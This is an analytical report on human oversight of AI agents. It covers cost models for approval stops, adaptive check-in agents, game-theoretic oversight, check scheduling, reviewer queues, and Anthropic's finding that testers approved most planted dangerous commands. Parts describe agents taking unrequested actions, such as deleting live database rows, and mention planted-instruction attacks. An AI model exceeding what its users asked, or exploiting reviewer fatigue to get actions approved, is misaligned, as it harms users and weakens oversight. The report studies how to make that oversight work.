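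If the action runs without a stop, the expected cost is p·L. With a stop, it is:

c + p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·D

The terms are the cost of the review, the harm the operator misses, and the cost of wrongful refusals. The stop pays when this total is less than p·L. Subtracting the missed harm from both sides gives the rule:

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

The left side is the loss that the operator prevents on average, and the right side is what it costs to ask.

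Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 100 is harmful, a harmful action loses $1,000, a review costs $2, and the operator wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions at a cost of $20 each. Stopping an action for review then costs an average of $2 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $20, or about $2.40. An operator who catches 80% of harmful actions prevents an average loss of $8 per action, so the stop is worth its cost. Anthropic reported a catch rate of 13.6% for its paid testers. At that rate, the operator prevents an average loss of only $1.36, which is less than the stop costs. The break-even catch rate is about 24%.

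The stop fails this test because the operator is ineffective. The action is still risky, with an expected loss of $10 each time it is taken without a stop. The team could make the action easier to undo, which lowers L, or show the risk more clearly, which may raise h. L also has to include other people's losses, or the rule will lead to too few stops.

Leaving out the catch rate can reverse the decision about whether to review an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an agent's actions that should run without review when errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. The best share is (c − H)/(2βH), when that is between 0 and 1, where c is the cost of a review, H is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. When H is about a third of the review cost, 78% of actions should run unreviewed.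 The share drops to 8% when H is 80% of the review cost, and to zero when H is higher than the review cost. In the example above, H is $10 and c is $2, so under this model a person should review every action, even if that person missed 86% of the harmful ones. However, the model accounts for errors that build on each other, and the simpler rule does not.

The simpler rule also treats h as fixed, but because of approval fatigue, adding one stop can make others less effective. Suppose an operator reviews 10 of the $1,000 actions a day and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The team considers adding stops for 100 actions a day that have the same 1% risk but would lose only $400. At a catch rate of 80%, each new stop prevents $3.20 for $2.40, a gain of about $80 a day. If the extra prompts lower the catch rate to 50%, each new stop prevents only $2, and the original 10 stops also lose part of their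 value. The team is then about $70 a day worse off than if it had added nothing. (How often a long task should stop is a related question, but this rule judges one action at a time.)

### Very large losses and unknown probabilities

Under the rule, a large enough possible loss justifies a stop even with a poor reviewer. If L in the example is raised to $10,000, an operator with a 13.6% catch rate prevents an average loss of $13.60 per action, and the stop costs $2.40. But the total expected cost with the stop is still about $89 per action, nearly all of it from harm the operator misses.

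The rule compares asking with not asking, but leaves out the option of forbidding the action. If forbidding it costs the user $20 in manual work whenever the action would have been harmless, the average cost is $19.80, much less than the cost of relying on this operator. Requiring approval is better only if the operator catches at least about 83% of harmful actions. When losses could be severe, a designer should therefore first consider whether the agent needs the ability at all.

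Averages can also mislead when a loss is too large to recover from. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but losing $1 million might put a small company out of business. If people could die, any value for L is open to dispute.

Often nobody knows p. A designer can instead calculate the probability at which a stop breaks even:

p* = (c + f·D) / (h·L + f·D)

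With the original figures and a catch rate of 80%, p* is 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, so the designer only has to judge whether the action is more likely than that to be harmful. With a catch rate of 13.6%, p* is about 1.8%. If the possible loss is $1 million and the operator catches 80% of harmful actions, stopping to ask is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 3 in a million. Hardly anyone knows an agent's error rate that precisely, so asking is a sensible default for such actions if the designer won't forbid them.

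We can't estimate p from incident reports, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cautions that its counts cover publicly reported failures and don't measure how often agents fail in use. Past frequency is even less informative if an attacker can influence what the agent reads, since the attacker chooses the timing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this exposure as a separate criterion.

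### Learning from the operator's decisions

A fixed rule also doesn't adapt to what the operator has approved before. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent of the same name that changes how often it checks in based on a developer's past decisions. They first surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worries were subtle bugs that get past review (13 engineers) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). The survey was small, and what experienced engineers want may differ from what would help them catch errors.

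A developer can give Hedwig hard rules, such as never writing to a folder of production settings, and the surrounding program enforces them regardless of the model's output. For other actions, a statistical classifier calculates a score from 13 features, including the size and type of the change, how much of the code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also run, but Hedwig marks them for later inspection. Only actions below 0.20 wait for the developer. Each decision then adjusts the classifier, so Hedwig pauses for approval more often on a file where the developer has refused a few changes, and less often where they have approved several in a row.

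To test this, Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from a cautious developer and, separately, 20 from a permissive one. Each version then did two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want to approve four of the changes. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others, while Claude Code, which had the preferences in an instruction file, stopped for two of the four. The permissive developer needed no stops, but Hedwig stopped four times, while Claude Code didn't stop at all.

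Each condition had only one run, and Hedwig could use its training decisions while Claude Code started without any. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. It suggests that Hedwig can adapt to different preferences, but no real developers took part.

A more basic problem is that Hedwig learns what the developer approves, which may not be what is safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain type of action is always harmful, and otherwise it is always harmless. If the developer catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, five independent approvals reduce the chance that this type is harmful from 1% to about 4 in a million. If the developer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same five approvals reduce it only to about 0.5%. A tired developer could therefore teach the agent to stop asking when it should still ask. Hedwig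 does record how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help.

Hedwig also does not yet use reversibility as a sign of risk. Running an action and listing it for later inspection is reasonable for an edit that the developer can revert, but not for a permanent deletion.

### The Oversight Game

Both the agent and the person could learn when oversight is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between the person and a control layer around an existing agent, which is left unchanged. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The control layer chooses whether to "play" (run the action) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action runs.

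The human has no way to stop an AI player that chooses to play rather than ask. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. A gate in the harness, by contrast, can hold an action whatever the agent chooses.

Their main result has two assumptions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single shared function, Φ, captures each player's incentive to change their own behaviour. Each player's value, meaning the total reward they can expect over time, then splits into two parts:

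AI player's value = Φ + U(AI)

Human's value = Φ + U(human)

The AI player's own choices can't change U(AI), and the human's own choices can't change U(human). The other assumption, called ask-burden, is that U(human) doesn't fall when the AI player switches from asking to playing, so being asked doesn't in itself benefit the human.

To prove this, suppose the AI player switches from asking to playing in one situation and does better as a result. U(AI) hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen. The human's value changes by the same rise in Φ plus the change in U(human), which by assumption isn't negative, so the switch can't have made the human worse off.

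The guarantee covers an agent's incentive to act alone, but only if its two assumptions hold, and it does not show that a given agent meets them. The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the human and the agent the same reward, and then the result is almost automatic, since anything that helps one helps the other. If their rewards differ from a common reward by at most κ, the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. At γ = 0.99, that is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards makes the guarantee weak.

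Overman and Bayati also prove a result for players who share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of strategies avoids unsafe actions entirely, the safe pair that needs the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalty alone without making the system unsafe. But somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe before the players can learn to avoid them, and doing so is much of the purpose of a hazard analysis.

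The first test of the shared reward used a small grid world. An agent was trained to reach a goal, and lava was then put in its path. With oversight, the players learned to avoid the lava completely, even though the simulated human only picked a random safe move when asked. The share of steps with an intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training on 114 scenarios, the AI player asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The "human" was also a language model, and it chose to oversee at 99.8% of risky points.

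These figures show that two models can learn when to coordinate. They don't measure how well a person would judge the action, because the scenarios guarantee a safe next step whenever the AI player asks and the human oversees. This is equivalent to a 100% catch rate in the expected-loss rule.

### Earned autonomy and rare cases

There is wide support for relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Principle 10 of that report calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Since nobody can approve every step of a long task, the principle also includes live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review as forms of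 oversight. It recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

The objection is that a good record on routine work may be weak evidence about rare cases. Statistics partly supports this. If an agent has completed n independent actions without harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of harm is below about 3/n. For the $1,000 action and an operator with an 80% catch rate, the break-even probability was 0.3%, so about 1,000 harmless actions would justify removing the stop. For a $1 million loss, it would take about a million. Someone must also have checked the results well enough to know that they were harmless.

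Even a million actions without a problem would be useful evidence only if future actions resemble them. In the lava experiment, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes in a world without lava and learned a route that ran straight through where all three lava patches would be. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on routine edits and note that its behaviour may differ on riskier work, such as changing login systems or moving data between databases.

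This is a good reason to limit which permissions an agent can earn, but not to make it keep asking about routine edits. Mistakes in routine edits usually do little harm, the agent builds a track record quickly, and fewer prompts may leave the operator more attentive to the important ones. A team can keep a separate record for each type of action and always require approval for irreversible ones. After 1,000 clean edits, the agent could edit without asking, but it would still have to ask before its first deletion.

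## How often should a long task stop for a check?

An agent can get a thirty-step task wrong even if no step is dangerous enough to need approval. If it picks the wrong week in the third step of planning a trip, it may then choose flights, a hotel and restaurants for that week. A user who checks only at the end has to find the mistake among thirty steps and wait while the agent repeats most of them. Checking after every step would catch the mistake immediately, but the user would have to follow the whole task and might as well do it alone.

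In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least of the user's time.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The researchers first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, such as filling a grocery cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Each person checked every step of the first task but only the results of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to interrupt the agent didn't solve the problem, because they still didn't know when to look.

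Most participants handled a bad result the same way. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for (confirm), then read the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one (diagnose). They told the agent how to fix it (correct) and waited while it repeated the work from that step on (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included a correction.

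The model built on this pattern assumes that every output is clearly right or wrong, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to check the steps out of order. It also assumes that a mistake spoils the steps that follow it. Finally, it assumes that once the user has confirmed a step, everything before it is correct, so a later search for an error starts from there.

### Finding the cheapest schedule

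Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The user's expected time from now until the task is correctly finished is:

T[i, j] = c + S·V[j] + Σ F(m)·[(m − i)·d + f + (j − m + 1)·r + V[m − 1]]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. S is the chance that all these steps are correct, and F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. The time costs are c for confirming, d for diagnosing one step, f for explaining a fix and r for redoing one step. V[j] is the expected time still to come after step j if the user follows the best schedule from there. (Zhou and colleagues also let the time costs differ from step to step.)

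The user always spends c on the check. If everything is correct, they carry on from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, they read m − i steps, explain the fix and wait for the agent to redo steps m to j. They have then confirmed the work only up to step m − 1, because the agent may get the repeated steps wrong too. The formula excludes the time for the agent's first attempt, which is the same under any schedule.

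To calculate T for an early step, we need V for later ones, so dynamic programming starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check. If only the last step is unconfirmed, there is one possible schedule, and the program calculates its T. It then moves back one step at a time, uses the values it already has to compare the possible next checks, and keeps the one with the lowest T. A 30-step task has over 500 million possible schedules, but the program has to compare only 465 pairs of i and j.

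We can work through a two-step task by hand. Let c, d and r all be 1. Like Zhou and colleagues, we leave f out when looking for the best schedule, because every error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it. We also assume that the user repeats the same schedule after an error.

If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the user has already confirmed the first, the expected cost of the second is:

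V[1] = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V[1]), which gives V[1] = 1.33

Checking after each step costs this amount twice, or 2.67 units. For a single check at the end, the cost is:

T = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), which gives T = 1.88

The 0.1 is the chance that the first step is wrong, in which case the user reads one step, waits for two and starts again. The 0.09 is the chance that only the second step is wrong.

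| Success rate per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |

At a success rate of 90%, four runs in five contain no error, so the extra check is usually wasted. The two schedules are equally efficient at a success rate of about 62%.

Zhou and colleagues' own example has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and again sets every duration to 1. The formula gives 9.7 units of time for a single check at the end and 9.0 for checking every step. The best schedule checks after the second step and again at the end, and takes 7.5. The first two steps have only a 49% chance of both being right, so checking them before the agent builds on them saves time. The schedule also adapts to what the user finds. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check comes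 after step 3.

A simpler rule applies when all steps are alike and the agent reruns everything since the last check when a check finds an error. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the best interval and relates it to older work on computers that produce undetected errors. The interval is roughly √(c/ε) steps, where c is the number of steps that take as much work as one check and ε is the chance of an error per step. If a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong, the agent should stop about every 10 steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, it should stop about every 32. A more reliable agent can go longer between checks, but a task of several hundred steps still needs some.

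### Testing the schedule with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents whose speed and errors they could control. The tasks were online shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They set the checks using success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, at which about one run in three would finish without an error. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place.

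The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but 17% less time diagnosing and 22% less redoing. Each confirmation was 38% shorter on average because there was less to look through. Afterwards, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

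The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the agent went wrong early and only 2% when it went wrong in the middle, and they added 4.5% when the error came late. Every pair of trials contained an error, although each participant also did one separate trial without one. Extra checks can only add time to a run without errors, so the average saving in ordinary use could be smaller than 13.54%. It could also be larger, because the experimenters spread the errors over the task, whereas under the model the first error is more likely to come early than late, and checks help most with early errors.

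The participants didn't try any other schedule with intermediate checks, but Zhou and colleagues compared theirs with randomly placed checks in a simulation. Tasks took longest with very few or very many random checks, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random rate. With steps this similar, most of the benefit seems to come from having about the right number of checks. Placement should matter more when some steps are much less reliable than others, and in another simulation the model put more checks around a group of unreliable steps.

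### What the model leaves out

The model includes only time, so a wrong click and a wrong payment count the same if both take ten seconds to redo. It also assumes that the agent can redo the step, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A team could first choose the actions that need approval because of the harm they could do, then use the model to schedule checks on the rest.

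The user in the model also never misses an error, but in five of the 40 early trials participants failed to identify one. An intermediate check can make a missed error harder to find, because the user then treats the faulty step as confirmed and starts any later search after it. The model would need a penalty for delivering a wrong result as well as a miss rate. With a miss rate alone, someone who approves everything without looking would finish the two-step task in one unit, faster than any careful user.

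Some of an agent's choices are not clearly right or wrong. One agent in the early study booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants couldn't say whether this was a mistake. For choices like this, showing the user two options and asking which they prefer is probably more useful than asking them to confirm one.

Finally, the participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked. A user who is in a meeting won't be there when the agent stops, and one supervising several agents may be busy with another.

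### How many agents can one operator supervise?

If a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and the software refers 10% of those calls to a person, people have 100 calls to review each hour. At 90 seconds each, those reviews take 2.5 hours of work, which is more than two operators can do in an hour.

The referral rate matters as much as the number of agents. If it were 20%, the same agents would create five hours of work an hour. A new model may also refer more or fewer cases than the old one. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the thresholds at which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini hand a decision to a person differed by 38 percentage points.

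Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a standard formula:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to deal with it. Each agent in the example needs a 90-second review every 30 minutes, so NT is 28.5 minutes, IT is 1.5 minutes and the fan-out is 20. An operator with 20 agents would always be busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, one operator can handle 14 agents. The company therefore needs four operators, since three would each be busy 83% of the time.

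Cummings and Mitchell mainly object that the formula ignores waiting. A drone may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to IT. If an agent waits 90 seconds on average before its review starts, the fan-out drops from 20 to 10.5. When they included waiting in predictions for a simulated drone mission, estimated capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. It still fell by 36% when the drones were automated enough to need the operator only for exceptions. They present even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

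A team should measure interaction time and include the time an operator needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a system for supervising drones, timed operators in three pilot sessions. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including a five-second allowance for understanding the situation, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds. An operator who opens an unfamiliar coding task may need much longer than five seconds to understand it.

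Programmers currently run far fewer than 14 agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who often run several coding agents at once, and eight of them usually ran three. One who ran five or six was almost constantly answering questions or redirecting an agent. These people also have to divide up the work and judge the results, which the 90-second reviews don't include. If each of the company's 50 agents finished one piece of work an hour and each piece took someone ten minutes to review, these reviews alone would add more than eight hours of work every hour.

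### Why requests wait

Requests arrive in clusters, so they have to queue even when operators have enough time on average. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models referrals as a single queue shared by several human experts. The table applies that arrangement to the company's 100 reviews an hour, assuming that requests arrive at random and review times vary a good deal around 90 seconds.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
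|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 83% | About 2 minutes |
| 4 | 63% | About 19 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | About 5 seconds |

Adding a fourth operator reduces waiting far more than adding a fifth. If the company split the agents equally among four operators, each with a separate queue, the operators would be just as busy, but the average wait would be two and a half minutes, because one operator could have a queue while another had nothing to do. With a shared queue, though, the operator often won't have followed the agent that is asking for a review. If that adds 30 seconds to each review, the average wait in the shared queue rises to about two minutes, which removes most of its advantage over separate queues.

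Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. In the model of a single review team in *Queue & AI* (2026), the average wait depends on how busy the team is, how long a review takes and how much review times vary. If nine reviews in ten take 40 seconds and the tenth takes nine minutes, the average review takes 90 seconds, but requests wait nearly four times as long as they would if every review took 90 seconds. Sending the long cases to a separate person could therefore shorten the wait for everyone else.

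With two operators, the company's backlog would grow by half an hour of work every hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take two hours to reach the front. The operators could rush, but their reviews would be less useful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on the time reviewers spend in each period, with the rest of the queue carried over to the next. The limit has to apply to the time they actually spend, because a quota based on estimated review times would overload them whenever the estimates were too low.

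A limit protects the operators' attention, which tends to decline as prompts increase, but it doesn't shorten the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) suggests letting the software accept a slightly higher risk of error when reviewers are short of time, so that it refers fewer cases. That may be acceptable for minor decisions, but for dangerous actions it would mean that an agent needs less permission when reviewers are busy. Running fewer agents until the operators catch up is slower but keeps the standard the same.

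### Which request comes first?

The simplest rule for ordering requests is first come, first served. If a five-minute review arrives just before two one-minute reviews, the three requests wait a total of 11 minutes. Taking the short ones first cuts the total to three minutes. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) lists both rules among earlier approaches to robots that share an operator. If the shortest request always goes first, a difficult one may never reach the front, and difficult requests may be the ones that most need a person.

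Requests should be ordered by how much harm or loss a delay would cause. An agent that is already doing damage should go first, and a seat reservation about to lapse is urgent even though little is at stake. An agent waiting for permission to delete a database does no harm while it waits, so it need not go first, even though the action is dangerous. The severity of an action is a better guide to how long the operator should spend on it than to its place in the queue. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes a similar idea from robotics, in which the software estimates how soon each robot will come to a stop and ranks the robots by that estimate.

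Robots can also decide whether to join the queue. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies*, they learn when a problem is worth interrupting the operator for, since otherwise the queue could grow without limit. A coding agent could do the same with optional questions, such as which of two file names the user prefers. It should always ask when an action requires approval, because otherwise a long queue would become a reason to act without permission.

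These rules only work if the operator knows that an agent is waiting. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed often discovered that an agent had stopped some time ago to ask a question. The signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Long and colleagues built a dashboard where each agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer. A separate planning screen flags tasks that would change the same file, so the user can run them one after the other.

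Sixteen developers tested the whole tool and completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with it than without it. At their busiest, they supervised one more agent on average when using the tool, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped them notice which agent needed their input, but they still had to read that agent's work to know what to tell it.

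### When nobody answers

An unanswered approval request should lapse, but the agent also has to do something in the meantime. For example, an agent that has locked a database table should release it before waiting, so that others can use it. If the decision can't wait, the harness can pass the request to a second person after a set time. Someone has to choose that person and the time in advance, and make sure the person is on duty.

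Waymo's driverless taxis show what can happen when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

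The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well. But according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

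Waiting is usually safe for a car that is unsure, but not when it is blocking a road. Staffing for the average number of requests didn't help when one power cut made many cars ask at the same time. Software agents that share a server could also all ask for help at once if the server failed. If all 50 of the company's agents did so, four operators, each handling one request at a time, would need about 19 minutes to answer them.

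Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. A company running coding agents could likewise group requests with the same cause and have an operator answer them all at once. The operator should spend more than 90 seconds on that answer, since a mistake would affect all 50 agents.

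## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the operator refuses the dangerous action. In a large experiment with a coding agent, people approved more than six of every seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

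The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a separate model that judges actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
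|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to what the automated reviewer caught. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful. If a refusal from either had been enough, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. People might do better than these testers if they had to judge only a few doubtful commands, without all the routine prompts.

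Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but it explains only a small part of the testers' misses, since they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If the early refusal rate had held throughout, testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands, only 36 more than they did. Fatigue would matter more for someone who answers prompts all day. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group, and part of the drop may come from differences between people, for example if the fastest clickers were the ones who reached 50 prompts.

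### How much weight the result can bear

The testers had no stake in the code. Developers may catch more dangerous commands on their own projects, because someone who could lose a week of work has more reason to read a delete command. Some testers may also have reasoned that nothing in a throwaway environment was worth protecting, so approving the command was not really a lapse. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The automated reviewer has no such reasons to be more or less careful, so the gap between it and a developer at work could be narrower than the experiment suggests.

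It is also unclear who the participants behind the 13.6% were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, calls them "paid developers". Software testers may know less about dangerous commands than developers do.

Every tester faced a single command that was clearly dangerous, so neither the 13.6% nor the 89% applies to a case like the agent deleting fourteen old branches, where the danger depends on who owns two of them. People would probably catch fewer faults like that from the prompt alone, unless they happened to know about the colleague's work, in which case they could do better than an automated reviewer that didn't know.

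Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. Any bias would matter most in the choice of commands. If they resembled the ones Anthropic had designed the reviewer to block, the 89% catch rate overstates how well the reviewer works in general. The human catch rate depends less on that choice, as long as the commands were clearly dangerous. Tripling the testers' catch rate would raise it to only 41%, so a bias would have to be very large to reverse the ranking. A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, so we can't tell how many harmless commands either the testers or the automated reviewer would have stopped.

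Anthropic also studied users' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved real projects, which partly answers the objection about the test environment. But users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, and flagged sessions alone don't show how common harm is across all sessions.

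Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation, mainly of a separate claim in the same article that none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode.

### A smaller experiment in which people did better

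The closest independent experiment, which was not a replication, had quite different results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, and others had a model review each one. The rest wrote rules in advance, such as never letting the agent spend money or requiring it to ask before deleting something.

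People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%. The 35 people in this group faced seven each, and 148 of the 245 went ahead. People who judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more than the rule-writers (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which implies a rate of roughly 60%. Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than the rule-writers (3.2 to 25.8), or roughly 54%. The difference between these last two rates could be due to chance.

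Yan's participants therefore caught over four times as large a share as Anthropic's testers, but they had several advantages. More than a third of the actions they reviewed were faults, each person answered at most 18 prompts, and they had all practised on eight examples beforehand. The prompts also covered everyday actions, such as sending a message or making a purchase, which people can judge without knowing programming. Yan's experiment used a different automated reviewer from Anthropic's, so it does not contradict the 89%. It suggests that people can be useful reviewers when they see few prompts, understand them and have reason to expect a fault.

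Reducing the number of prompts alone did not stop people from approving unrequested actions. The standing rules cut the average from 18 prompts to 10.9, but the people who wrote them approved unrequested actions more often than anyone else. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the run. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

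### Why dangerous prompts get through

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. An operator who has approved forty prompts with the same layout and button, none followed by harm, has learned to click the button when a prompt appears. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing the same effect with security warnings. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation, though tiredness or boredom would look the same.

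Even a fresh operator may miss dangerous actions because they are rare. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. They call this the prevalence effect. It happens partly because people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they hardly ever see.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each command gives the operator a feeling of suspicion that we can score. Harmless commands score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator refuses every command that scores above a threshold t. If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, and one missed danger is as bad as w needless refusals, the best threshold is:

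t = 1 + ½ · ln[(1 − p) / (p·w)]

| Dangerous commands | Weight of a miss (w) | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 1.3 | 74% | 9% |

The operator is equally good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones in all three rows. When danger is rare and every error counts the same, the best policy is to approve nearly everything. The operator then makes fewer than one error per 100 decisions but misses 90% of the dangerous commands. With seven faults in 18 actions, as in Yan's experiment, the same operator would catch 78% of them.

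The last row uses the earlier example, in which a missed dangerous command costs $1,000 and a needless refusal costs $20. An operator who weighs the two errors this way catches 74% of dangerous commands but also refuses 9% of harmless ones. Anthropic's testers had no reason to weigh a miss so heavily, since nothing of theirs was at risk. The numbers are invented, and real people don't calculate thresholds, but the model shows that an operator can be paying attention and still have a low catch rate.

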